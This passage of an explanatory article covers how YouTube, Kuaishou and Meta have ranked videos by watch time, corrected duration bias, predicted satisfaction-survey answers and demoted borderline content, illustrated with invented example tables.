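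Autoplay further weakens the link between minutes and interest because it starts the next video without requiring the viewer to choose it. The minutes add up until the viewer decides to stop, even if the viewer has left the room. Goodrow told Business Insider in 2015 that YouTube wanted to offer a similar experience, that of a television that always had on the show you were most likely to watch. Goodrow later acknowledged on YouTube's blog that "not all watchtime is equal," and gave the example of staying up late watching random videos when a language lesson or a cooking tutorial would have been a better use of the time.

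These effects all follow from the formula, but it does not show how large they were. Much of what creators believed about length rested on weaker evidence. Tubefilter's *Cracking YouTube In 2017* (2017) reported that videos of 7 to 16 minutes performed up to 50% better than shorter or longer ones, and that videos watched for an average of five to eight minutes got the most views. But the videos compared differed in much more than length. If established channels make longer videos and also have larger audiences, for example, stretching a four-minute video to eight minutes would not bring in those audiences.

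The advice also became outdated quickly. In 2012 Goodrow told WNYC Studios that the amount of time people spent watching mattered, not only the percentage of the video they watched. By that rule, watching three minutes of a ten-minute video counted for more than watching half of a five-minute one. Nine years later, a creator asked Goodrow about exactly this choice, and Goodrow answered that it depended on which video the viewer was likely to find more satisfying (Tubefilter, 2021).

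### Duration bias

Better evidence that watch time favours length comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 320 million daily users. Zhan and colleagues, most of whom worked there, examined more than 20 billion views and found that people spent more time on longer videos. They also found that, over 11 months, the app progressively shifted towards showing longer videos. They withheld the counts for each length as confidential, so only the direction of the shift is public.

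Ranking by watch time creates a problem called duration bias. If two videos interest a user equally, the longer one usually gets more minutes, and an accurate prediction should include this. But length also affects which videos the system shows, so long videos get more showings and the model gets more examples of them to learn from. In YouTube's method, those examples also count for more because they are weighted by time watched. The model then learns long videos well and short ones badly, and its next recommendations shift the data further toward long videos.

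Zheng, Gao and colleagues found in *DVR* (2022) that several leading models exaggerated the gap in watch time between long and short videos in their training data. The models predicted more time for long videos and less for short ones than users actually spent. When the models chose what to recommend, they picked almost no short videos.

YouTube's method also had to be changed to work on Kuaishou, which shows one full-screen video at a time and so has no click to predict. Zhan and colleagues marked a view as positive if it was longer than 60% of all views. This made 40% of the data positive, rather than a few per cent. Dividing by 1 − 0.4 would make the odds about 67% too high as an estimate of watch time, so they had to multiply the result by 0.6.

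Their own correction has four steps:

1. Sort past views into groups by the length of the video, with equal numbers of views in each.
2. Replace each watch time with its rank within the group, from 0 for the shortest view to 1 for the longest.
3. Train one model to predict these ranks.
4. For a new video, predict the rank and convert it back into seconds using the watch times in its group.

Suppose a nine-second view of a ten-second clip is longer than 80% of views of similar clips, while a 20-second view of a one-minute clip is longer than only half. The model trains on 0.8 and 0.5 instead of the seconds watched, so the longer clip no longer dominates training just because its watch times are larger. In a test on 135 million views, the method ordered pairs of videos correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 69% for the YouTube-style method and 68% for a model that predicted seconds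 directly. Dividing the clips into about 30 groups worked best, because with many more, each group held too little data.

Kuaishou then tried the new method for 24 hours on 5% of its users, more than 15 million people. Their total watch time rose by 0.746% compared with users whose feed relied on direct prediction, a large gain for a company whose typical improvement was about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. The company adopted the method throughout the app.

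The correction therefore makes watch time a more accurate target, but not a better one. In the example, the last step converts 0.8 back to 9 seconds and 0.5 back to 20 seconds, so the one-minute clip still ranks first.

*DVR* goes further by changing the target. Its measure, watch-time gain, takes a view's watch time, subtracts the average for videos of similar length, and divides by the standard deviation. If views of ten-second clips average seven seconds with a standard deviation of two, a nine-second view scores +1. If views of one-minute clips average 20 seconds, a 20-second view scores 0. The shorter clip therefore ranks first, and making a video longer doesn't by itself raise its score.

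Zhao, Cai and colleagues pointed out in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) that this measure wrongly treats everyone who finishes a video as equally interested. In their data, the share of people who gave explicit feedback varied considerably among videos played to the end. If two people finish a 15-second clip, the log records 15 seconds for both, even if one would have left a second later and the other would have watched for two minutes. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate how long each person would have watched if the video had been long enough. Their model improved recommendations on three datasets and in a live test.

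But the estimate still equates interest with willingness to spend time. Someone who learned in 15 seconds how to stop a tap dripping has no reason to watch for another two minutes, so the video would get a low score even though it taught them what they needed.

Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *DADF* (2026) and *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) model the distribution of watch times, not only the average. An average of 12 seconds can mean that everyone watched for about 12 seconds, or that half the viewers left at once and the other half stayed for 24. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) treats a user's preference as a hidden quantity behind the measurements. Kuaishou's findings may not carry over to YouTube, where people choose most videos from thumbnails and video lengths vary much more.

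### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012 YouTube made watch time the target for the whole company. At a leadership meeting, its technical head, Shishir Mehrotra, set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. In Doerr's account, this was a tenfold increase. YouTube had reported over four billion hours of viewing a month that August, or about 130 million a day, so the increase was nearer eightfold.

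YouTube was about a third of the way to a billion hours of daily viewing when Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014. Daily viewing had passed 500 million hours by July 2015, according to a Business Insider source, and it reached a billion in October 2016. WBUR (2019) attributed 700 million of those daily hours to videos that YouTube's algorithm had recommended. The ranking was only one cause of the growth, since many more people had smartphones in 2016 than in 2012.

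With this goal in place, watch time was the objective at every level, from the company's target to the score of a single video. A change that filled sessions with padded videos could raise the ranking score, pass the launch test and bring the company closer to its goal. When someone at a 2017 conference asked how the engineers chose what to aim for, Covington answered, "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric."

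That remark appears in *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2019 that the Daily Herald also carried. Bloomberg spoke to more than 20 current and recent employees. They said staff had warned for years about false and inflammatory videos, a problem engineers called "bad virality", and that managers had not acted for fear of reducing engagement. One employee had wanted to stop recommending videos that came close to breaking the hate speech rules, and another had wanted to track their popularity in a spreadsheet.

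Before leaving Google in 2016, the privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger formally proposed that YouTube keep videos that nearly broke its rules on the site but stop recommending them. The proposal reached the head of policy and YouTube rejected it, though the company adopted a similar rule in January 2019. Around early 2018, another employee grouped videos from the "alt-right", a loose far-right movement, into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming.

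YouTube also considered paying creators by engagement, including how long people watched, instead of by the advertisements on their own videos. The plan, called Project Bean, was partly meant to help creators whose subjects put advertisers off, such as sex educators. It would also have paid creators for provoking outrage if that kept people watching. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected the plan in October 2017. Two people told Bloomberg that he did so partly because it might steer viewers further towards what they already believed.

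YouTube disputed that it put engagement above everything else. A spokeswoman said the company had spent the previous two years working on its content problems, and that since 2017 its recommendations had used a measure of "responsibility" that included satisfaction surveys. She also said that extreme content generally does not perform well on YouTube. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that the company defended the original switch by saying it had adopted watch time to reduce clickbait.

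YouTube adopted watch time partly to reduce clickbait, and in the invented table the change does reduce it. The interviews are good evidence that staff raised concerns and that managers put growth first, even though most interviewees spoke anonymously and some had left unhappy. They are much weaker evidence that ranking by watch time caused extreme videos to spread. A category can have high engagement because many people already want it, and testing the cause would require comparing what users saw under different rankings. If the employee built the mock category fairly, it is some evidence against the claim that such videos did poorly, but nobody outside YouTube can check this.

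YouTube has since given up the assumption behind its 2012 switch to watch time. "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable," a YouTube executive named Beaupré said in 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Bergen and Shaw reported that by 2019 YouTube was already using a new internal measure, "quality watch time," to guide its search results, advertising and payments to creators, but had not yet settled how to define it.

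## How are satisfaction surveys turned into a ranking score?

Asking viewers is the simplest way to find out whether they think their time was well spent. A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged partly by surveying viewers.

Surveys reach so few viewings that platforms have to predict most of the answers, and they use similar methods to do it. They choose viewings at random and ask one question about each. They adjust for some people being more likely to answer than others, then train a model to predict how any user would answer about any video. They check the model's predictions against answers kept out of the training data, then add the predictions to the value function. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues were already using surveys of this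 kind.

### Valued watch time

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and counts their time on it as valued watch time only if they give it four or five. Someone who spends 40 minutes on a series they rate two stars and 20 minutes on a language lesson they rate five has 60 minutes of watch time but only 20 of valued watch time. YouTube also asks people who give low or high ratings why they did so, for example whether they found the video inspirational or meaningful.

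To rank the four invented videos this way, we multiply the expected minutes per showing by the share of viewers who would give the video four or five stars:

| Video | Expected minutes per showing | Viewers rating it 4 or 5 stars | Valued minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: false health video that its viewers love | 0.32 | 90% | 0.288 |
| B: tutorial | 0.30 | 80% | 0.240 |
| C: long drama compilation | 0.72 | 30% | 0.216 |
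| A: misleading thumbnail | 0.06 | 5% | 0.003 |

The drama compilation, which led by watch time, falls to third, and the tutorial rises to second. The false health video comes first because viewers' ratings don't reflect mistakes they haven't noticed. YouTube acknowledges this problem with the example of people who report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat.

The calculation assumes that a viewer's rating does not depend on how long they watched. The scores in the middle of the table are close enough that this assumption can affect the ranking. If the 30% who like the compilation watched for 14 minutes and everyone else for about 11, the average would still be 12 minutes, but the compilation's valued minutes would rise to 0.252. That would put it above the tutorial if the tutorial's figure stayed the same.

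Watch time tells a platform something about satisfaction, but it probably leaves out enough to make a survey worthwhile. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than two million viewings with survey answers on a large commercial platform. Most of its authors worked at Google, and the platform was probably YouTube, though the paper does not name it. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item. But the share finished varied widely within each rating, and people who had finished the same share of an item often gave it very different ratings.

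### Choosing the question

Small changes in wording can change what a survey measures. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking "Does this post make you angry?" and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. Facebook has used a "worth your time" question, which sets a low bar. In practice, the answers do little to separate videos that were somewhat worth watching from those that were very much worth watching.

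This bunching makes a measure such as valued watch time less informative. If 90% of viewings were rated four or five stars, valued watch time would be only 10% lower than ordinary watch time overall, and for most videos the two would be nearly the same. One remedy is to offer more positive options. A 2018 YouTube survey had the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", so only one of the five was negative.

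Even an undemanding survey question can help identify bad content. In 2020 Facebook tested ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to its "worth your time" question. According to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days, even though Facebook had not asked anyone whether the posts were true. People must have been less likely to call false posts worth their time, or the model must have linked low ratings to features that false posts tended to share.

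*Retentive Relevance*, a paper from Facebook's parent company, Meta, is the most direct public comparison of wordings. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users in 18 countries three questions, each to a separate sample, and collected 58,872 to 76,263 answers per question. They then tested whether an answer helped predict if the user would come back and watch videos the next day, when added to a model that already used 28 days of the user's history, their activity that day, and details of the video.

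| Question added to the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. The gain is striking for one answer about one video, but people were asked almost exactly what the test measures. People can also expect to return for more of something they think wastes their time. So the result supports using this question to predict return visits, but doesn't show that the question measures a video's worth better than the other two do.

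The timing of the question limits what people can report. Meta's survey appeared immediately after the video, when viewers remembered the experience clearly but could not yet have tried a tutorial's advice.

### Correcting for who answers

People choose whether to answer a survey, so surveying randomly chosen viewings does not produce a random sample of answers. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reported that users of a large Google system answered about 2% of the surveys they saw. Response rates were higher where ratings were higher, so satisfied viewers were overrepresented.

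The distortion can be large when satisfied viewers reply more often than dissatisfied ones. For example, if a platform surveys 600 satisfied viewers and 400 dissatisfied ones, and 3% of the satisfied viewers reply but only 1% of the others do, it gets 18 good ratings and 4 bad ones. It would conclude that 82% of viewers were satisfied, when the true figure is 60%.

The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each answer by 1 divided by the probability of getting it. Each good rating in the example would count as 1/0.03, or about 33 viewers, and each bad one as 1/0.01, or 100 viewers. The 18 good ratings then represent 600 viewers and the 4 bad ones 400, which gives the correct share of 60% good.

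In practice the platform does not know these probabilities, so it has to predict them. Google's researchers trained one neural network to do two jobs: predict the rating, using the surveys that people answered, and predict whether someone would answer at all, using every survey that people saw. Both predictions drew on the same information about the user, the item and the circumstances, such as the device and time of day. The network minimised

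loss = Σ (1 / predicted probability of answering) × (error in predicted rating)

plus the error in predicting who would answer. The sum covers only answered surveys.

Because so few people replied, the researchers trained the response predictor on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then scaled its output back to the true rate. They also limited the weights. Otherwise, one answer from a user with a predicted response rate of 0.1% would count as much as 30 answers from users with a rate of 3%, and a single careless click could noticeably shift the model. They set the smallest weight using the 75th percentile of predicted response rates and the largest using the 25th. This left some bias but made the results more stable.

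In a live test, this correction reduced unsatisfying engagement overall compared with the uncorrected model. The reduction was largest among groups of users who seldom answered surveys, but unsatisfying engagement rose slightly in the group that answered most often.

The correction works only to the extent that the platform's data can distinguish likely responders from unlikely ones, a limitation that better engineering cannot fully remove. In the example, if satisfied and dissatisfied viewers looked identical in the data, the model would predict the same 2.2% response rate for all of them. Every answer would then get the same weight, and the estimate would stay at 82%.

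Nonresponse can also distort experiments that use surveys to compare two rankings. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) notes that the bias remains even when a company assigns users to the rankings at random. If a new ranking annoys some people so much that they stop answering surveys, its average rating may rise even though nobody is happier.

Other platforms have used similar methods for a narrower purpose. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model with bias correction that a platform built to reduce unpleasant experiences. After launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the rate at which survey respondents called content inappropriate by 2.06%. These figures are for the whole model, so they do not show how much the bias correction contributed.

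### Predicting the answers nobody gave

At Google, only one in thousands of engagement records came with a survey answer. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* describes how researchers there trained a model on these few answers to predict the probability that a user was satisfied. They counted four and five stars as satisfied and anything lower as unsatisfied. Since most answers were positive, a model could be right most of the time by always predicting satisfaction. The researchers therefore gave each low rating three to five times the weight of a high one in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the true proportions of high and low ratings.

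The survey model also reused what a much larger model had learned about users and items from engagement. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) describes a similar approach for Facebook's "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons. A person might use the buttons once a month but like or comment on posts every day. Facebook first trained its model to predict likes and shares, then adjusted it using the much smaller number of button responses.

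Even when people answer, their meaning may be unclear. Meta gives the example of someone who clicks "Show Less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible. They may want to see less of the cousin, or fewer posts about cars. The model has to infer which one from how that person and similar people behave elsewhere.

To check its model, YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data and compares them with the predictions. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a weak correlation with actual answers, around 0.2, though it could do better in some cases. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, videos with predicted ratings two standard deviations above average will receive actual ratings only 0.4 standard deviations above average, on average. Under the same assumption, when two videos' predictions differ by one standard deviation, the one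 with the higher prediction will get the better answer about 56% of the time.

A correlation of 0.2 can still improve a feed because a small advantage adds up over billions of choices, but it is too weak to reliably predict whether a particular viewer will like a particular video. Some of the error comes from the answers themselves. The same person may give the same video three stars on a bad day and four on a good one, and no model could predict both. Several platforms also found that one model's accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics, so overall accuracy can hide poor results on the topics that matter most.

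Overall accuracy can also overstate how useful a model is for ranking. Google's researchers found that a model given only the user's history and circumstances predicted survey answers as well as one given only information about the item, perhaps because some people are generous raters. A model can predict a generous rater's answers well from user information alone, but it will give every video on that person's screen the same score, which doesn't help order them. Accuracy improved when the model had both kinds of information, so the item did matter. A platform should therefore test whether the model can distinguish between videos shown to the same person.

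### Adding the prediction to the ranking

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube system that scored a few hundred candidate videos. For each video, it predicted engagement behaviours, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction behaviours, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. Cunningham and colleagues say that the satisfaction group included survey answers. One neural network made all the predictions, but it could weight its several internal parts differently for each one. It could therefore learn clicks and ratings together without having to treat them alike.

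The system combined the predictions by weighted multiplication, and engineers set the weights by hand to get the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. One way to do this is to raise each prediction to the power of its weight before multiplying. For the invented videos, this gives

score = expected minutes per showing × (share giving 4 or 5 stars)ʷ

where w is the weight on satisfaction. A weight of 0 gives ordinary watch time, and a weight of 1 gives valued watch time.

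| Weight on satisfaction | C: drama | D: false health video | B: tutorial | A: misleading thumbnail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.720 | 0.320 | 0.300 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.394 | 0.304 | 0.268 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.259 | 0.192 | 0.0002 |

At a weight of 0.5, the ranking includes satisfaction but keeps the same order as watch time alone. The drama loses first place only when the weight passes about 0.74. A platform can therefore say truthfully that it ranks by satisfaction while the surveys change very little of what people see, and outsiders cannot tell unless they know the weight. No positive weight puts the tutorial above the false health video, because the health video has both more watch time and higher ratings.

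Google also tested predicted satisfaction at an earlier stage, in a system that chooses candidates for the final ranking. This system uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions lead to the most reward. Here the action is recommending an item, and the reward comes from how the user responds to it and to later items, with later rewards counting for less. If the reward is engagement alone, the system learns to recommend whatever produces engagement. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, the researchers multiplied the two:

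reward = engagement × predicted probability that the user is satisfied

Multiplying by the probability reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. A stricter rule worked better. It multiplied as before when the predicted probability was above 0.75 and otherwise gave the item no reward. If we measure engagement in minutes and use the shares in the invented table as predictions, a view of the drama would receive a reward of 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 under plain multiplication and nothing under the stricter rule. A view of the tutorial would receive 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 under both. But the stricter rule gives no reward to a video with a predicted probability of 0.74 while one at 0.76 keeps most of its reward, and the model is far too inaccurate to tell them apart reliably.

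The test ran for over a month. Compared with users whose candidates came from a system rewarded for engagement alone, five-star answers rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals fell by 3.03%.

Survey answers were so scarce that the main measure of success was a prediction from a separate evaluation model, which estimated how satisfied users were with everything they had watched. By this measure, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. The evaluation model and the survey model used for ranking had different designs and inputs, but if both learned from the same kind of survey answers, they could overrate the same videos. Recommending more of those videos would then look like an improvement. Predicting satisfied or unsatisfied worked better than predicting the number of stars,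 and the researchers suspected this was because it matched how the evaluation model had been trained. The changes in likes and dislikes are a useful check because the survey model used neither.

### Facebook Reels in 2026

In January 2026, Meta described how it had added survey predictions to Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, it asks viewers one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. It collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for sampling and nonresponse. It then reduces each answer to yes or no, which removes some of the noise but also the difference between a mild yes and a strong one.

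The main ranking model already predicts likes, shares, watch time and other behaviour. Meta trained a small additional model that takes those predictions and some new features of the user and the video as inputs, and estimates the probability that the user would say the video matched their interests. The small model needs far fewer survey answers than a full ranking model would, because most of the learning has already happened in the main model.

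Meta compared the method with the rule of thumb it had previously used to infer interests. Precision (the share of videos marked as matches that users agreed with) rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall (the share of all true matches that the method found) rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

Together, these figures imply that users considered about 39% of the videos in the test data a match. For every 1,000 videos, the results would be roughly as follows:

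| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as a match, correctly | 178 | 260 |
| Marked as a match, wrongly | 191 | 151 |
| True matches missed | 215 | 133 |

Most of the videos the old rule marked as matches were not matches. Always predicting "no match" would have been correct about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The survey model is clearly better, though more than a third of the videos it marks as matches are not matches.

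Facebook uses the predictions at two stages. In the final ranking, they are one input to the value function, giving videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and demoting those with low predicted interest. Earlier, when the system gathers candidates, the predictions help it identify a user's true interests and look for more videos that match them. The earlier use may matter more for niche videos, because the final ranking can only boost videos that have already been selected as candidates.

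In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. The changes in ratings are encouraging but unsurprising, since Meta had trained the model to predict answers to this kind of question. The engagement figure is harder to interpret because it is about 50 times the 0.1% that Kuaishou considered a typical improvement, and Meta's announcement did not define total engagement or give a margin of error.

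Bakhshi and colleagues reported much smaller effects when the final ranking of a large video feed, possibly the same one, included predicted answers to their question about returning. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026) and the like rate rose by 0.169%. Negative signals changed more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. This kind of survey model may be better at removing videos people dislike than at finding ones they love.

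Their formula shows how limited the role of a survey can be. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the system changes the ordinary ranking score only when p is high or low:

- if p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed boost, α
- if p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p), where β is between 0 and 1
- otherwise, it leaves the score unchanged

For the invented videos, the ordinary score is expected minutes, and p is the share of four- and five-star responses. The drama has a score of 0.72 and a p of 0.30, so it loses at most 0.08 and keeps at least 0.64. The false health video has a score of 0.32, so it would need a boost of at least about 0.32, doubling its score, to overtake the drama. The tutorial gets the same boost as the false health video. With a smaller boost, the drama would still come first, as it did before the surveys.

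### How much of the score still comes from engagement?

A ranking score that includes survey predictions still depends on engagement in two ways. First, the survey prediction is one of many inputs to the value function, and the others are mostly predictions of behaviour such as clicks and watch time. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024), a Google paper about combining predictions to improve long-term satisfaction, also starts from predictions of what users will do. Second, the model that predicts survey answers often relies on the same behaviour predictions, as it does at Facebook.

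The survey model is therefore partly a way to find better weights for engagement. It might learn, for instance, that a long viewing time is a good sign if the user is also likely to share the video, but a poor one if they are likely to do nothing else. These patterns can vary by person. If someone shares everything they watch, including videos they rate one or two stars, YouTube's system learns to give that person's shares little weight. Learning weights from survey answers is an improvement over having engineers choose them by intuition.

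A model that predicts satisfaction only from predicted clicks, likes and viewing time must give the same score to two repair tutorials that match on all three, even if viewers find one much more useful. This is true however many people answer the survey. A creator who finds a way to get more likes may also raise a video's predicted satisfaction without making it more satisfying, at least until enough new survey answers correct the model.

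Bakhshi and colleagues found that no single action they measured, such as liking, sharing or skipping a video, was much help in predicting how a user answered the question about returning. They take this as evidence that the survey adds new information. The finding also suggests that a model relying mainly on engagement will have trouble predicting the answers, although several actions together may predict them better than any one alone.

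Platforms can reduce this dependence by giving the survey model more information about the video. Meta says that whether a video matches someone's interests depends on its audio, production style and mood as well as its topic, and the company's Reels model includes some features of the content. But a model with more inputs and more internal connections needs more survey answers to train on. Google's researchers warned that with so few answers, a large model could memorise its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to other viewings. Surveying more people would help, but each extra survey interrupts someone's viewing.

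## Why did platforms also demote borderline content?

YouTube doesn't want to recommend flat-Earth videos, even to people who would rate them highly. It says its responsibility to society can take priority over clicks, watch time and survey answers. It demotes such videos, which lowers their ranking scores but leaves them on the site.

In the invented table, the false health video came first by valued watch time. Suppose the platform recognises that the video is false and cuts its score to a tenth:

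| Video | Valued minutes per showing | After the demotion |
|---|---|---|
| B: tutorial | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| C: long drama compilation | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| D: false health video that its viewers love | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| A: misleading thumbnail | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The tutorial now ranks first, as it would have after any cut of more than about 17%. This correction has to come from someone who knows the health claim is false, so surveys could not have supplied it.

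YouTube and Facebook have both demoted borderline content, which comes close to breaking a platform's rules without breaking them. Facebook originally justified this more by what people click on and share than by whether the content was true.

### Engagement near the line

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published a note on how the company polices content. The Dutch health ministry has released a copy that a Facebook employee sent to a working group on misinformation (VWS, 2020). Zuckerberg wrote that wherever Facebook draws the line between allowed and banned content, people engage more on average with posts closer to it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." He said this was true of almost every category, including revealing photos that fell short of nudity and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech. He gave no figures for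 how much engagement rises.

If Zuckerberg was right, people who want attention on Facebook have an incentive to post things that are almost against the rules. His remedy was to train classifiers to detect borderline posts and show them to fewer people the closer they came to breaking the rules. The hypothetical figures below show how steep the penalty has to be.

| Post | Engagements per 1,000 showings | Share of showings it keeps | Engagements after demotion |
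|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Provocative | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Just inside the rules | 50 | 30% | 15 |

Before the demotion, the post just inside the rules gets 2.5 times as much engagement as the mild one, and afterwards it gets less. If the platform only halved its showings, the post would still get 25 engagements to the mild post's 20 and remain the best choice for its author. To remove the incentive, the platform has to cut showings by a larger factor than engagement rises, which here means leaving the post less than 40% of them.

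Zuckerberg also considered banning more content. He thought this would not solve the problem, because engagement would rise near the new line just as it had near the old one. Banning the last kind of post in the table would make the provocative post the most rewarding. But that post is milder than the one it replaces, so a stricter rule can reduce harm even if creators keep posting close to the line. It would also require Facebook to remove posts it had been willing to host.

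### YouTube's 2019 demotion

In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend less borderline content and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures for serious illnesses, claims that the Earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about events such as the 9/11 attacks. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of its videos. The videos stayed up and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

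YouTube had already stopped recommending some narrower categories, starting with racy and violent videos in 2011. The 2019 method relies on people to judge the content and on software to apply their judgements across the site:

1. Evaluators assess a sample of videos and channels, using rating guidelines that anyone can read. YouTube also consults experts such as doctors on health topics.
2. They consider whether the content is inaccurate or misleading, whether it is insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. YouTube combines their answers into a score.
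3. A classifier learns to reproduce the evaluators' judgements and scores the remaining videos.
4. YouTube demotes every video that the classifier marks as borderline.

The evaluators also judge how authoritative a video is. They ask whether it delivers what it promises, what expertise its subject requires, what reputation the speaker and channel have, and whether it is meant as satire. On news and information topics, YouTube promotes videos with higher scores.

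YouTube reported that watch time in the United States on borderline videos recommended to non-subscribers fell by 70% in 2019. This figure leaves out views by subscribers and views that came from searches or links on other websites. YouTube did not say how many hours people had watched before the drop. If it used the same classifier to demote borderline videos and to count them, the figure also leaves out any that the classifier missed.

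YouTube said that by March 2021 it was demoting borderline videos in every country where it operates, and that it aimed to keep views of them from non-subscribed recommendations below 0.5% of views. If borderline videos took the same share of time as of views, 0.5% of a billion hours of daily viewing would be five million hours a day.

### Do Facebook and YouTube contradict each other?

YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average than other content. It points out that people upload far more videos claiming that the Earth is flat than that it is round, yet the flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average.

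This example doesn't contradict Zuckerberg, who was writing about how people respond to a post once they see it. A video's views also depend on how many people the platform shows it to. Suppose YouTube shows a flat-Earth video to 1,000 people who like conspiracy theories, and 10% of them click. It shows a geography video to 20,000 people, and 4% click. The geography video gets 800 views and the flat-Earth video gets 100, even though people shown the flat-Earth video were 2.5 times as likely to click. YouTube was already demoting flat-Earth videos when it made the comparison, which would also have reduced their views.

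The two companies also count different things as engagement. Someone angry about a Facebook post may comment on it or share it with a complaint, both of which count, while someone angry about a YouTube video may just stop watching.

Still, some disagreement remains. YouTube's denial covers engagement in general, not only views, and it has some support from a test in which watch time rose slightly after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Neither company has published the data needed to settle this. A fair test would show randomly chosen users borderline and ordinary videos in the same positions on the screen and compare the responses.

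In a personalised feed, though, the average matters less than YouTube's argument suggests. Suppose 2% of people would watch a flat-Earth video for 20 minutes and everyone else would leave at once. The average watch time would be only 0.4 minutes, but a recommender system that predicts well would show the video mainly to that 2%, for whom it would predict 20 minutes. YouTube says borderline content satisfies only a very small portion of its viewers. Without a demotion, the system would keep recommending it to those viewers.

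### Did YouTube recommend fewer conspiracy videos?

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked YouTube's claims from outside the company in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the newest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels, collected the first 20 recommendations shown beside it, and kept the 1,000 videos recommended most often that day. They were not logged in, so nobody's viewing history influenced the results.

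A classifier then used each video's title, description, tags, transcript and comments to estimate whether it promoted a conspiracy theory. In a test on 340 videos, 78% of those it marked as conspiracy videos really were, and it found 86% of the conspiracy videos in the set.

Faddoul and colleagues analyzed more than 8 million recommendations. The share that led to conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% around the end of 2018 and fell briefly to 3% in early June 2019, which is roughly the 70% drop that YouTube later reported for watch time. When they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the weighted share rose again after May 2019 and ended only 40% below its level at the time of YouTube's announcement.

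YouTube seems to have demoted videos mainly by channel. Ten channels that had accounted for more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 accounted for less than 0.5% afterwards. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of the five mixed conspiracy videos with legitimate ones. The subject of a video also mattered. YouTube rarely recommended videos about a flat Earth, miracle cures and 9/11, the three examples in its announcement, but it kept recommending videos about aliens building the pyramids, the end of the world, and QAnon, a conspiracy theory based on anonymous posts about supposed American government secrets.

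Conspiracy videos were unusually common when YouTube announced the policy, so their share might have fallen somewhat without it. That explanation fits the near disappearance of ten particular channels much less well. Faddoul and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the later rise: creators may have learned how to avoid the demotion, YouTube may have replaced manual checks with automatic ones, or it may have relaxed its criteria. The growth of the mixed channels suggests another weakness, which is that a conspiracy video can escape demotion if YouTube trusts the channel as a whole.

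### What did people see after 2019?

Faddoul and colleagues recorded what YouTube recommended to a visitor with no history, which may differ a lot from what it recommends to a regular user. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked regular users instead. For its *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them report any video they regretted watching. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them reported 3,362 videos.

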